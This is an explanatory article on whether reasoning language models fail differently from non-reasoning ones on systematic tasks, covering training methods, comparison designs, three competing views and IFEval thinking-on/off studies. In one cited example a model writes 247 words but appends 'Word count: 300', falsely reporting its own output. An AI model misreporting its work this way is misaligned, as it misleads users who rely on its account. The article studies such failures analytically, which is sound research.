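# Do reasoning models fail differently from non-reasoning models on systematic tasks?

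## Reasoning models, their counterparts, and how the two are compared

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. Its non-reasoning counterpart answers at once or after a short explanation. Reasoning models score far higher on tests of mathematics and programming, but the scores don't show whether their remaining failures are the same as their counterparts'. A reasoning model might miss only some of the questions its counterpart misses. It might also fix some of those errors but miss questions its counterpart gets right, or get the same question wrong for a different reason. The difference matters to anyone choosing a model for a job, and to people who read the chain of thought for signs of whether a model is safe.

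### From base model to reasoning model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because both are plausible continuations. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses, and usually also on pairs of responses in which one is better. A reasoning model gets different further training, which teaches it to write a trace (the text of its chain of thought) and then a final answer.

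The openly documented Olmo 3 family contains all of these. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model from the Allen Institute for AI and the models trained from it. Instruct gives short, direct responses, Think writes a trace before answering, and RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

Reinforcement learning means that the model tries, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the version that uses tasks with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, writes 16 responses. A program checks whether the final answer is right and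 whether the response keeps its reasoning and its answer in the marked places. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage of response *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and, ignoring the format reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the right responses, including their traces, more likely and those of the wrong responses less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

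This training can produce long traces even when it doesn't reward length. If trying a second approach or rechecking a step makes a correct answer more likely, training favours responses that include it. During DeepSeek's run, the average response grew steadily longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It is less clear how much of this behaviour the training created. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models sometimes already check their own work, and that reinforcement learning does not always strengthen this habit.

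Developers often add a shortcut by training a model on traces that another model wrote. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that Olmo 3 Think began with about 2.3 million such traces from two other reasoning models. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.

Training a model to reason is different from prompting it to reason. If a user adds "Let's think step by step" to a question, an ordinary instruction-tuned model will write out some intermediate steps, but its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. Its output also differs from a reasoning model's. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two Qwen models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its sample prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 700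 tokens per problem and never used "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively". The reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,400 tokens per problem and used such words 83,703 times over the whole evaluation.

### Systematic tasks and blind spots

In a systematic task, one fixed rule determines the right answer to every instance, regardless of the instance's length or wording. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a reply follows the instruction "Write the reply without commas", whatever its topic. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, consists of instructions of this kind. Such tasks are useful for studying failure because wrong answers are unambiguous and researchers can change the size or wording of an instance without changing the rule.

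A blind spot is a feature of the input that reliably leads a model to make the same mistake, whatever the rest of the question contains. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an example from a test of how models judge sources, some of which contained impossible statistics. For every model, the study's index of how the model treated a source differed by no more than 0.03 between impossible and valid statistics, whether the chain of thought was on or off.

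### Four designs, ranked by what they hold fixed

To learn how reasoning affects errors, researchers need to compare two models that differ as little as possible except in reasoning. They use four designs, which the table lists from least to most controlled.

| Design | Held fixed | Still free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different makers | The questions | Training data, training method, tokenizer, size, answer length, token limit, prompt |
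| Variants in one family | The maker, often the tokenizer and part of the data | Generation, size, later training data, answer length, token limit, prompt |
| Two models trained from one base | Pretraining, size, tokenizer | Later training data and objectives, answer length, token limit, prompt |
| One set of weights, thinking on and off | All training, size, tokenizer | Answer length, effect of the token limit, the part of the prompt that sets the mode |

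(The tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens.)

Comparing models from different makers can be misleading. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored models on emotional-support conversations, which are not a systematic task, but the lesson carries over. Their comparison of separate models had suggested that reasoning lowers scores. They then turned reasoning on and off within each of 11 models and found no significant decrease in any. The pooled change was +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57), and they retracted their earlier interpretation.

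Comparing models within one family helps less than one might expect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning trace switched off solved 24% of the AIME 2024 problems, against under 7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither model wrote a trace, so the trace cannot explain the gap. Qwen3 is a newer generation, pretrained on about twice as many tokens. Test conditions also matter. Wang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 59.94% on MATH500 in one table and 75.42% in another. The weights are the same, so some difference in how the tests were run must account for the 15 points, which is as large as many of the effects researchers look for in such comparisons.

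Comparing two models trained from the same base removes differences in pretraining. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) used this design for logic questions in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, and they sensibly also ran the non-reasoning models with a request to think step by step. The comparison is still not fully controlled, because they set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero for the non-reasoning models and left it at the default for the reasoning models. They also give the size of their Qwen reasoning model as 80 billion parameters in one place and 30 billion in another. Its non-reasoning counterpart has 30 billion, so the two could share a base only if the 30 billion figure is correct.

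Karouzos and colleagues take their other pair from the Olmo family. They point out that Olmo 3 Instruct is trained from the Think branch, after that branch has learned from its 2.3 million traces, rather than from the base model, so the "non-reasoning" model has had reasoning training too. Even the base model's pretraining included some thinking traces near the end. The branches then learn from different data. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compares the same branches for safety and concludes that the differences in data and objectives rule out attributing the result to reasoning alone.

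The strictest design compares a model with itself. This is possible with hybrid models, which have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off while the weights stay the same. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off in Qwen3 by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the response, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) records that Qwen replaced the hybrids with separate Instruct and Thinking models in July 2025. The family therefore supports both of the stricter designs.

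Comparing the same model with thinking on and off still leaves some confounds. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged about 11,400 tokens with thinking on and 4,100 with it off, so a limit of 8,000 would cut off many more of the thinking responses, and a scorer would mark those wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens in both modes for this comparison. The length of the final answer can also change with the mode, and a longer answer has more chances to break a formatting rule, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, found that a drop of 8.5 percentage points on rules about exact form shrank to around 2 when he compared only answers of similar length. The mode switch itself can also fail. Althoubi describes an earlier attempt in which a hosting provider accepted the instruction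 to change modes but ignored it.

### What a switch leaves out

Switching thinking on or off in a hybrid model isolates the effect of the trace but not of the reasoning training, which the model has had in both modes. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team describes teaching its largest models long reasoning, first through example traces and then through reinforcement learning, before training them on a mixture of responses with and without traces. The smaller models learned both modes from the outputs of the larger ones. Qwen3 with thinking off is therefore a reasoning model answering without a trace, which is quite different from a model that never learned to write one.

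Reasoning training can change a model's answers even when the model writes no reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how models interpret the word "some". In everyday speech, "some students passed" suggests that not all did, while the literal meaning allows that all did. The study scored the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, so the model wrote no reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model gave the everyday reading 75.6% of the time. After training on thinking traces, the rate was 39.7%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same base, it was 78.2%, so the shift depends on how the model is trained. Comparing one model with reasoning turned on and off would miss such a change, because it is present in both modes.

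Wang and colleagues roughly estimated the size of this omission by training three copies of one base model on 80,000 examples each. The copy trained only on direct answers scored 53.1% on MATH500, while the hybrid scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off. Comparing the hybrid's two modes shows a gap of about 9 points but misses the 24 points between the direct-answer copy and the hybrid with thinking off. Those 24 points are an imperfect measure of the skill this comparison hides, because much of the hybrid's reasoning moved into its visible answers when thinking was off. These answers averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the direct-answer copy. The released Qwen3 models also reason in their visible answers, and an automated judge found reasoning in 92–100% of their thinking-off responses on three benchmarks.

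Researchers can also force a dedicated reasoning model to skip its reasoning trace. When Karouzos and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 Think, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school word problems and by 32% on geometry. The variety among its final answers did not recover, which they interpret as a sign that training had built the loss into the weights. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because Olmo 3 Think, unlike Qwen3, had not been trained to answer after an empty thinking block.

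Which of the four designs is best depends on the question. Turning reasoning on and off in a single model is the strongest way to measure the effect of writing a reasoning trace. Comparing two models trained from the same base is better for measuring the effect of learning to write one, provided their training data are matched.

### Four senses of "fail differently"

Two models may miss other questions. This is the plainest sense, and a list of right and wrong marks is enough to test it.

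Reasoning models may also make different kinds of error from their counterparts, even on the same question. Ozeki and colleagues asked whether "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". The inference is valid in classical logic, but almost everyone rejects it. The reasoning models they tested nearly always accepted it. A model that accepted it because it misread the sentence would get the same score, though its mistake would be quite different.

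Two models can both fail a problem on all eight tries but differ in how much their wrong answers vary. One might answer 41 every time, while the other gives eight different numbers. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to a question are the same. In this example, the index is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. The variation matters because people often sample a model several times and take the most common answer. Three right answers out of eight win that vote if the five wrong ones all differ, but lose if all five are the same.

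Finally, the error may be more or less visible in the text. A one-word answer gives a reader no steps to inspect, while a trace may show the false step, show a correction, or read smoothly to a wrong result. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models, against 3–15% for comparison models. However, more self-correction does not guarantee that a reader can spot the wrong answers.

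A result in one of these senses is weak evidence about the others. For example, two models could miss exactly the same questions and still differ in the kind, spread and visibility of their errors.

### A hundred questions

Even the simplest sense of "fail differently" takes some care to measure. Suppose a model takes the same 100-question test twice, once with thinking on and once with it off.

| | Thinking off: right | Thinking off: wrong |
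|---|---|---|
| Thinking on: right | 67 | 8 |
| Thinking on: wrong | 8 | 17 |

Both modes score 75, so they would tie on a leaderboard, but they disagree on 16 questions. They also share most of their failures. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect both modes to get about 6 of the same questions wrong and to disagree on about 38.

The 16 disagreements between the two modes may not all be due to thinking, because models usually sample their output with some randomness, so two runs of the *same* mode also disagree. That same-mode disagreement rate is the baseline to subtract. If two thinking-on runs differ on 10 questions, and so do two thinking-off runs, that leaves only 6 of the 16 disagreements to attribute to the change of mode.

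Let *p* be the chance that the model gets a given question right with thinking on, and *q* the chance with it off. Two independent runs in different modes disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two independent runs in the same mode disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) with thinking on, or 2*q*(1 − *q*) with it off. Subtracting the average of these two same-mode probabilities from the first probability leaves (*p* − *q*)². The average of this excess over all the questions is zero only if the modes have the same chance of success on every question. An average excess of 6 in 100 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points per question (the square root of 0.06), which is large for two modes with identical scores.

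Senthil Kumar's results for Qwen3-8B on IFEval resemble the invented case. The model scored 75.05% with thinking off and 73.75% with it on, and 11.6% of prompts changed between pass and fail. He used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so rerunning the same prompts would hardly change the results. A useful baseline for those changes would need another source of variation, such as trivial rewordings of the prompts.

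## Three answers to whether the failures differ

Researchers and critics mostly give one of three answers. The first, which we can call the delay view, is that reasoning models fail in the same ways as non-reasoning models, but on harder instances. The exchange view is that reasoning removes some errors and introduces others, so a total score can hide the change. The artefact view is that most reported failures come from the test, or from weak and outdated models, and shrink as models improve.

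### The delay view

1. A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict text, so it does better when the right answer is probable text and the task is a common one.
2. Reasoning training builds on this prediction and doesn't replace it.
3. A trace is more predicted text, so the same pull towards the probable can act on each of its steps.
4. Writing out the steps lets a model get further before an error ruins the answer, but it adds nothing that applies a rule exactly.
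5. Therefore reasoning models fail for the same reasons as their counterparts, only on harder instances.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, infer the mistakes a system is likely to make from the pressures that shaped it. In their tests, which included decoding ciphers, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 did much better than older models but still showed "the same qualitative trends". They suggest two ways for the bias to enter a trace. The model may drift towards probable words as it writes, or it may compare several lines of reasoning and favour the one with the most probable answer. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, so premise 2 was an inference for o1, but it is true of DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 Think.

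*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), reaches a similar conclusion from puzzles that grow in size. It reports that thinking models "delay this collapse" but end up against the same limits as non-thinking models. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a reason to expect this. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

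Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In this account, the reasoning trace fills the model's context with text that makes a right answer more probable, much as mumbling related words can help a person remember something. Training on more examples lets the model follow a procedure further but doesn't necessarily teach it the procedure.

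Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) presents a theorem that a model's advantage in choosing the right step decays exponentially along a single long path. However, the theorem assumes that the model never backtracks, and reasoning models often do. McCoy and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that a full remedy might need components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as one that runs Python code.

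In Shojaee and colleagues' own results, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better on the easiest puzzles. This fits the delay view badly, because if reasoning only moved failures to harder instances, it shouldn't add any on easy ones.

### The exchange view

1. A trace gives a model room to count, to plan the parts of an answer and to recheck its steps, which removes some errors.
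2. The trace also changes the answer that follows it, for example its length or how closely it keeps to the request, which adds other errors.
3. The removed errors and the added errors fall on different questions.
4. Gains and losses on different questions can nearly cancel in a total.
5. Therefore the two kinds of model can fail differently even when they score the same.

The main support comes from studies that switch thinking on and off in the same model. Senthil Kumar found that 10–20% of prompts in instruction-following tests switched between pass and fail, and concluded that thinking "changes the pattern of errors". Earlier work had found that reasoning makes models more confident in their wrong answers, and Althoubi's measurements indicate that it also makes those answers more alike.

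The largest changes come from *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming tasks. With thinking turned on, Doubao-1.6's reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, while "context confusion", which the paper treats as a failure to adhere to the task, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%. The six error categories add up to 43% with thinking off and 84% with it on, so if they are non-overlapping shares of all answers, thinking made the model much worse overall. The example supports premises 1 and 2 but not the idea of a hidden change, since a total score would have revealed it.

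Scores can also improve in more than one way. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, thinking models made fewer logical errors than instruction-tuned models on two benchmarks that combine images and text. On some other benchmarks, they made more errors but recovered from them more often. Two models whose scores improve equally could therefore have quite different traces.

Someone who holds the delay view could accept all of this. If a longer answer breaks a ban on commas, for example, the error is new, but it may come from the same tendency to write probable text that leads models to break such bans with thinking off. The on/off studies are good evidence about where errors occur, but weaker evidence about why.

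### The artefact view

1. A model gets a long task right only if every step is right and it has room to write its answer.
2. A wrong mark can therefore come from one slip, a token limit or a faulty question, even if the model has the right method.
3. Many reported breakdowns come from tests with these problems, or from models that are now weak or old.
4. Small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can finish.
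5. Therefore most reported failures are poor evidence about reasoning itself, and they will shrink as tests and models improve.

People who defend this view disagree about what went wrong. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributes the failures in the Apple test to token limits and unsolvable puzzles, and calls for evaluations that "distinguish reasoning from typing". Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the unsolvable puzzles, but they maintain that the models also fail on much smaller ones.

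Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept that the failures are real. They separate planning, which means deciding on the steps, from execution, which means carrying them out. Even when they gave models the plan and all the necessary facts, the models made mistakes after enough steps. They conclude that critics have misread failures of execution as an inability to reason. The distinction is valid, but either kind of failure is a problem for a user who needs 1,000 correct steps.

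Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong", that they came from a quirk of training, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck also said that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so the claim does not seem to rest on a rerun of the same puzzles. There is some independent evidence that newer models behave differently. The Apple researchers saw traces get shorter as models approached the point where they failed, but *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's traces grow in proportion to plan length on a block-stacking puzzle.

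The best support for the artefact view comes from reasoning models' mathematical results in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) describes the conjecture as a famous 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models only retrieve solutions from their training data.

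Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but attributes it partly to months of expert human guidance, to Lean and to a huge library of formal mathematics. Few other fields have such resources. The unit distance result is better evidence against this objection than the Riemann proof, because Bubeck presents it as the product of the model's own chain of thought, without Lean.

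Marcus's stronger objection, made about an earlier set of OpenAI results in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), is that nobody outside the company knows the failure rate. If a model's attempts at a proof fail 99 times in 100, it will still find a correct one after about 100 attempts on average, provided a checker can recognise it. Mathematical breakthroughs therefore show what reasoning models can do at their best, but not how often they go wrong, which is what a systematic task measures. The breakthroughs are strong evidence against a low ceiling on reasoning and weak evidence about whether the remaining failures resemble those of non-reasoning models.

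### One rule applied 10, 100 and 1,000 times

Suppose a prompt gives a model a list of 10, 100 or 1,000 two-digit numbers and tells it to add them one at a time, keeping only the last two digits of the total after each step. The model must reply with only the final two digits.

Sinha and colleagues give a simple formula for tasks like this. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. The length at which this chance falls to *s* is

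*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | All 10 right | All 100 right | All 1,000 right | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 |

Each row is almost the same curve as the one above it, stretched tenfold. If the first row showed a non-reasoning model and the second a reasoning model, proponents of the delay view would call this the same failure at a greater length, while proponents of the artefact view would call it a shrinking failure. Both descriptions are correct, so any disagreement between the two views must be about something other than the curve's basic shape.

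None of these authors discusses this exact example, but their premises suggest the following predictions.

| | Delay view | Exchange view | Artefact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Both models succeed at 10. The reasoning model is far ahead at 100. Both collapse by 1,000 or at some greater length. | Reasoning may not help at 10 and could hurt. It helps at 100. The result at 1,000 depends on which errors dominate. | A current reasoning model does well at all three lengths if it has enough room. Its counterpart fails early. |
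| Kind of error | The same in both models, with more errors when the right total or the rule is unusual. | Fewer slips in addition, but more replies that break the format, and wrong totals that repeat. | Occasional slips, answers cut off by a limit and lists that stop early. |
| Trace | Longer for unusual versions of the rule, then shorter near the point of collapse. | Sometimes a correct total, followed by a reply that breaks the format. | The right method throughout, at a length proportional to the list, with an identifiable slip or stop. |

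An unusual version of the rule might be the same sums in base 9. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 sometimes wrote far more tokens for the rare version of a task than for the common one, even when its accuracy was nearly equal on both. Equal scores at 10 steps can therefore be consistent with the delay view, provided that the model needs more tokens for the unusual version.

The evidence against the delay view's prediction for 1,000 steps is stronger. On a similar running-total task, Sinha and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Defenders of the delay view can predict the collapse at 10,000 steps instead, but if they can always raise the number, no measurement of accuracy will refute them. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*,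 considers it part of the problem that nobody can know in advance at which size a given model will fail. That is a good reason to distrust a model on an untested length, but it doesn't show that reasoning and non-reasoning models fail for the same reason.

Sinha and colleagues also found a departure from their formula that supports the exchange view. In tasks with many turns, non-thinking models become more likely to make a mistake after earlier mistakes appear in their context, but thinking models do not. A thinking model and a non-thinking model could therefore start with the same accuracy per step and still fail differently, because earlier errors would make later ones more likely only in the non-thinking model.

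### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions that experiments can address.

1. **Does a reasoning model often miss questions that its counterpart gets right?** The exchange view needs this to happen more often than random variation between runs would explain. The delay view has no good account of it on easy questions.
2. **Do wrong answers repeat?** Random slips should scatter. A pull towards one probable answer should make errors repeat in both kinds of model, and Althoubi's version of the exchange view says that thinking makes them repeat more.
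3. **Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacked?** If it does, premise 4 of the delay view becomes much less plausible. If it only makes existing abilities more dependable, the old limits may remain.
4. **Do long tasks still defeat a model that has a solvable problem, enough room and the procedure in its prompt?** The artefact view predicts that most of the failures will disappear, except for slips that become rarer with each generation of models.
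5. **Do improbable answers still cost accuracy in current models?** McCoy and colleagues tested a preview of o1 from September 2024. The effect could have faded since, as the artefact view would suggest, or moved to harder questions.
6. **Can a reader find the error in the trace?** A slip in a written sum is there to find. If the sum is right and only the reply is wrong, or if each step reads plausibly on the way to a wrong total, checking the trace may give a reader false confidence.

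## Whether both kinds of model miss the same questions

In studies that compare results question by question, a model with thinking on mostly misses questions that it also misses with thinking off, but it also misses some that it gets right with thinking off. The exchange view depends on how common these new misses are and whether they follow a pattern. The evidence for it is strongest on rules about the form of an answer and much weaker on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

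### Small changes in the total, larger changes underneath

Senthil Kumar gave all 541 IFEval prompts to five sizes of Qwen3, with thinking on and off. Each prompt contains one to three checkable rules from 25 types, and the model passes only if its final answer follows every rule. Thinking lowered the pass rate at every size, by between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points. The table converts his percentages into numbers of prompts and splits the 10–20% of prompts whose result changed into those the model passed only with thinking and those it passed only without it.

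| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Fixed by thinking | Broken by thinking | Failed in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 338 | 319 | 45 | 64 | 158 |
| Qwen3-4B | 395 | 382 | 30 | 43 | 116 |
| Qwen3-8B | 406 | 399 | 28 | 35 | 107 |
| Qwen3-14B | 414 | 411 | 26 | 29 | 101 |
| Qwen3-32B | 412 | 400 | 25 | 37 | 104 |

Most failures with thinking on also occurred with thinking off. Qwen3-8B failed 142 prompts with thinking on and 107 of those same prompts with it off. If failures in the two modes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 35. Across the five sizes, the overlap was 71–78% of the failures with thinking on.

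The lower totals are weak evidence that thinking hurts. With thinking, the smallest model failed 64 prompts it had passed without it, and passed 45 it had failed. If each changed prompt were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The splits at the other sizes are even more likely to occur by chance, because fewer prompts changed.

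### Counting improves and exact form suffers

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule into three groups. "Planning" rules require the model to count or to coordinate parts of its answer, for example to write at least 300 words or to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. "Precision" rules can be broken by one stray token. They include bans on commas, answers entirely in lowercase, and exact closing phrases. The remaining 11 types are "neutral". In Qwen3, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning rules and lowered it by 8.5 points on precision rules. The pass rate on neutral rules hardly changed (+0.6 points).

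These figures can't establish the split by themselves, because he made the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. A group made of rule types that got worse will show a fall even if every change was noise. He therefore applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent. In all four, thinking raised scores on planning rules (by 10.6 to 20.1 points) and lowered them on precision rules (by 5.3 to 9.6). Unlike Qwen3's, their total scores rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three models and stayed level in the fourth. Random changes would not follow the same grouping in a second model family, so this is the study's best evidence for the exchange view. However, both families were tested on the same 541 prompts, and the pattern might look different on another set.

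Much of the precision penalty comes from longer answers. With thinking on, the mean answer length rose by 11 to 67 words across model sizes, but the typical answer got longer only in the smallest model, so a minority of answers must have become much longer. Among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 30%, the penalty was only 1.6 points. It was 1.8 points with a 20% limit and 2.3 points with a 10% limit. The gain on planning rules persisted in all three comparisons, at 3.6 to 4.7 points.

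However, even the 30% limit keeps only 58% of the pairs, and it discards those in which thinking changed the length most. The matched figures are relevant to why thinking hurts precision, but a user who wants a reply without commas still faces the full 8.5-point drop, because a comma breaks the rule even if it appears only because thinking made the answer longer.

The penalty does not appear in every recent model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on tasks that involve manipulating individual characters, but barely changed Gemma4-31B's accuracy on four of these tasks that Gemma had nearly mastered.

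### Writing about a rule and following it

To test whether models break rules because the rules drop out of their reasoning, Senthil Kumar cut each trace into overlapping windows, scored each window's relevance to the rule with a small search-ranking model, and used the highest score for the whole trace. The correlation between this score and success was practically zero for planning rules (about 0.02), about 0.15 for neutral rules and about −0.05 for precision rules. A second measure of relevance gave +0.21 for precision rules, so the sign of that correlation is unreliable.

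The 39 planning cases in which thinking turned a pass into a fail had the highest average relevance of any outcome, 2.82, compared with 0.99 where both modes passed. The rule's absence from the trace therefore can't explain those failures. Senthil Kumar proposes an "execution gap", in which the trace contains the right plan but the answer doesn't carry it out. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of 150 words each to reach a minimum of 300, but wrote 247 words and added "Word count: 300" at the end.

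His other example fits this explanation less well. The prompt asked for an employee evaluation form with fewer than six uses of the letter "i". In its trace, Qwen3-4B checked words one by one, wrongly found an "i" in "Teamwork", and counted five in total, but its answer contained 69. The reasoning was wrong before the answer began. A relevance score doesn't distinguish a correct count from a wrong one, because both are about the rule. The correlation of 0.02 therefore shows that writing about a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it, but it doesn't show that the plans were sound.

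### A patching experiment with a doubtful control

Senthil Kumar also used activation patching to look for the cause of the changes inside the model. This technique copies internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from a run that succeeded into one that failed. If the second run now succeeds, the copied activations presumably contributed to the success. He copied only activations computed while the model processed the prompt, one layer and one component at a time, and had the model write its whole response again. At least one patch restored success in 52% of 156 precision cases and 31% of 59 planning cases. He suggests that the information needed for precision rules is often available before the model writes anything, while the benefit for planning rules depends more on the trace.

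This interpretation has a problem. In models like Qwen3, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts for the two modes differ only at the end, where an empty thinking block turns thinking off, and the patches stop before that block. The copied activations should therefore equal the ones they replace, apart from rounding errors, and the patches should do almost nothing.

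If so, some answers probably changed because of rounding, or because the patching code ran the model slightly differently from the original test. The results look consistent with this. Success rates for patches to the two main components of a layer differed by at most 1.2 points, and in cases where any patch worked, about 77% of all the patches did. Rerunning the failed cases without a patch would settle this. Until then, the experiment adds little to the case for two kinds of failure. If answers did change for these reasons, the ’case for an exchange may even be weaker, because many of the changes between modes could reverse without a change of mode.

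### How many questions would change anyway

Disagreement between modes is hard to interpret without the baseline described earlier, which is how often two runs of the same mode disagree. Senthil Kumar does not report this baseline. He repeated the Qwen3 tests with two other random seeds but reports only the totals, in which the difference between modes changed by up to 0.55 points, or about three prompts. The seed should have had no effect with greedy decoding, so something else must have varied slightly between runs.

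The baseline can be large on other tasks. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test built around scientific simulation software, GPT-5.1 attempted the same 200 questions four times, with tools. It got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. Two runs chosen at random disagree half the time on a question the model got right in one or three of the four runs, and two-thirds of the time on a question it got right in two. Two runs therefore disagreed on 30–39% of the 200 questions on average, more than Qwen3's two modes did on IFEval.

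Newer models can also vary from run to run. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ran two OpenAI models three times each on 25 solvable problems. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of the problems in all three runs, even though the uncertainty ranges of their first-run scores overlapped.

These rates cannot simply be subtracted from the IFEval figures, because the tasks and settings differ. But they do mean that a change on 10–20% of prompts is not, on its own, evidence of an exchange. The consistent split by rule type is better evidence, because noise should not favour word-count rules over comma rules.

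### Earlier findings on instruction following

Two studies from May 2025 had already found that reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering IFEval prompts, and 13 of 14 did worse. Llama-3-8B followed 59.0% of the rules in the prompts, down from 75.2%. The drop was much smaller for models trained to reason than for those only prompted to. DeepSeek-R1 followed 83.3% of the rules, against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% with its thinking mode on.

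Li and colleagues also reviewed all 541 prompts by hand, which partly checks Senthil Kumar's later planning and precision groups. They too found that reasoning helped with letter counts but led to stray commas, capital letters in lowercase answers, and English in answers that should have been entirely in another language. However, they found that reasoning helped with putting the whole answer in quotation marks and hurt with staying within a word limit. Senthil Kumar classifies both the opposite way. The broad split may be real, but it is uncertain which tasks belong in each group.

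*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of reasoning training. Its benchmark, MathIF, adds rules such as "no commas" to 420 mathematics problems. The base model Qwen2.5-7B followed every rule in 16.0% of the problems. This fell to 7.9% after training on long reasoning traces, and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Accuracy on mathematics roughly doubled in both cases.

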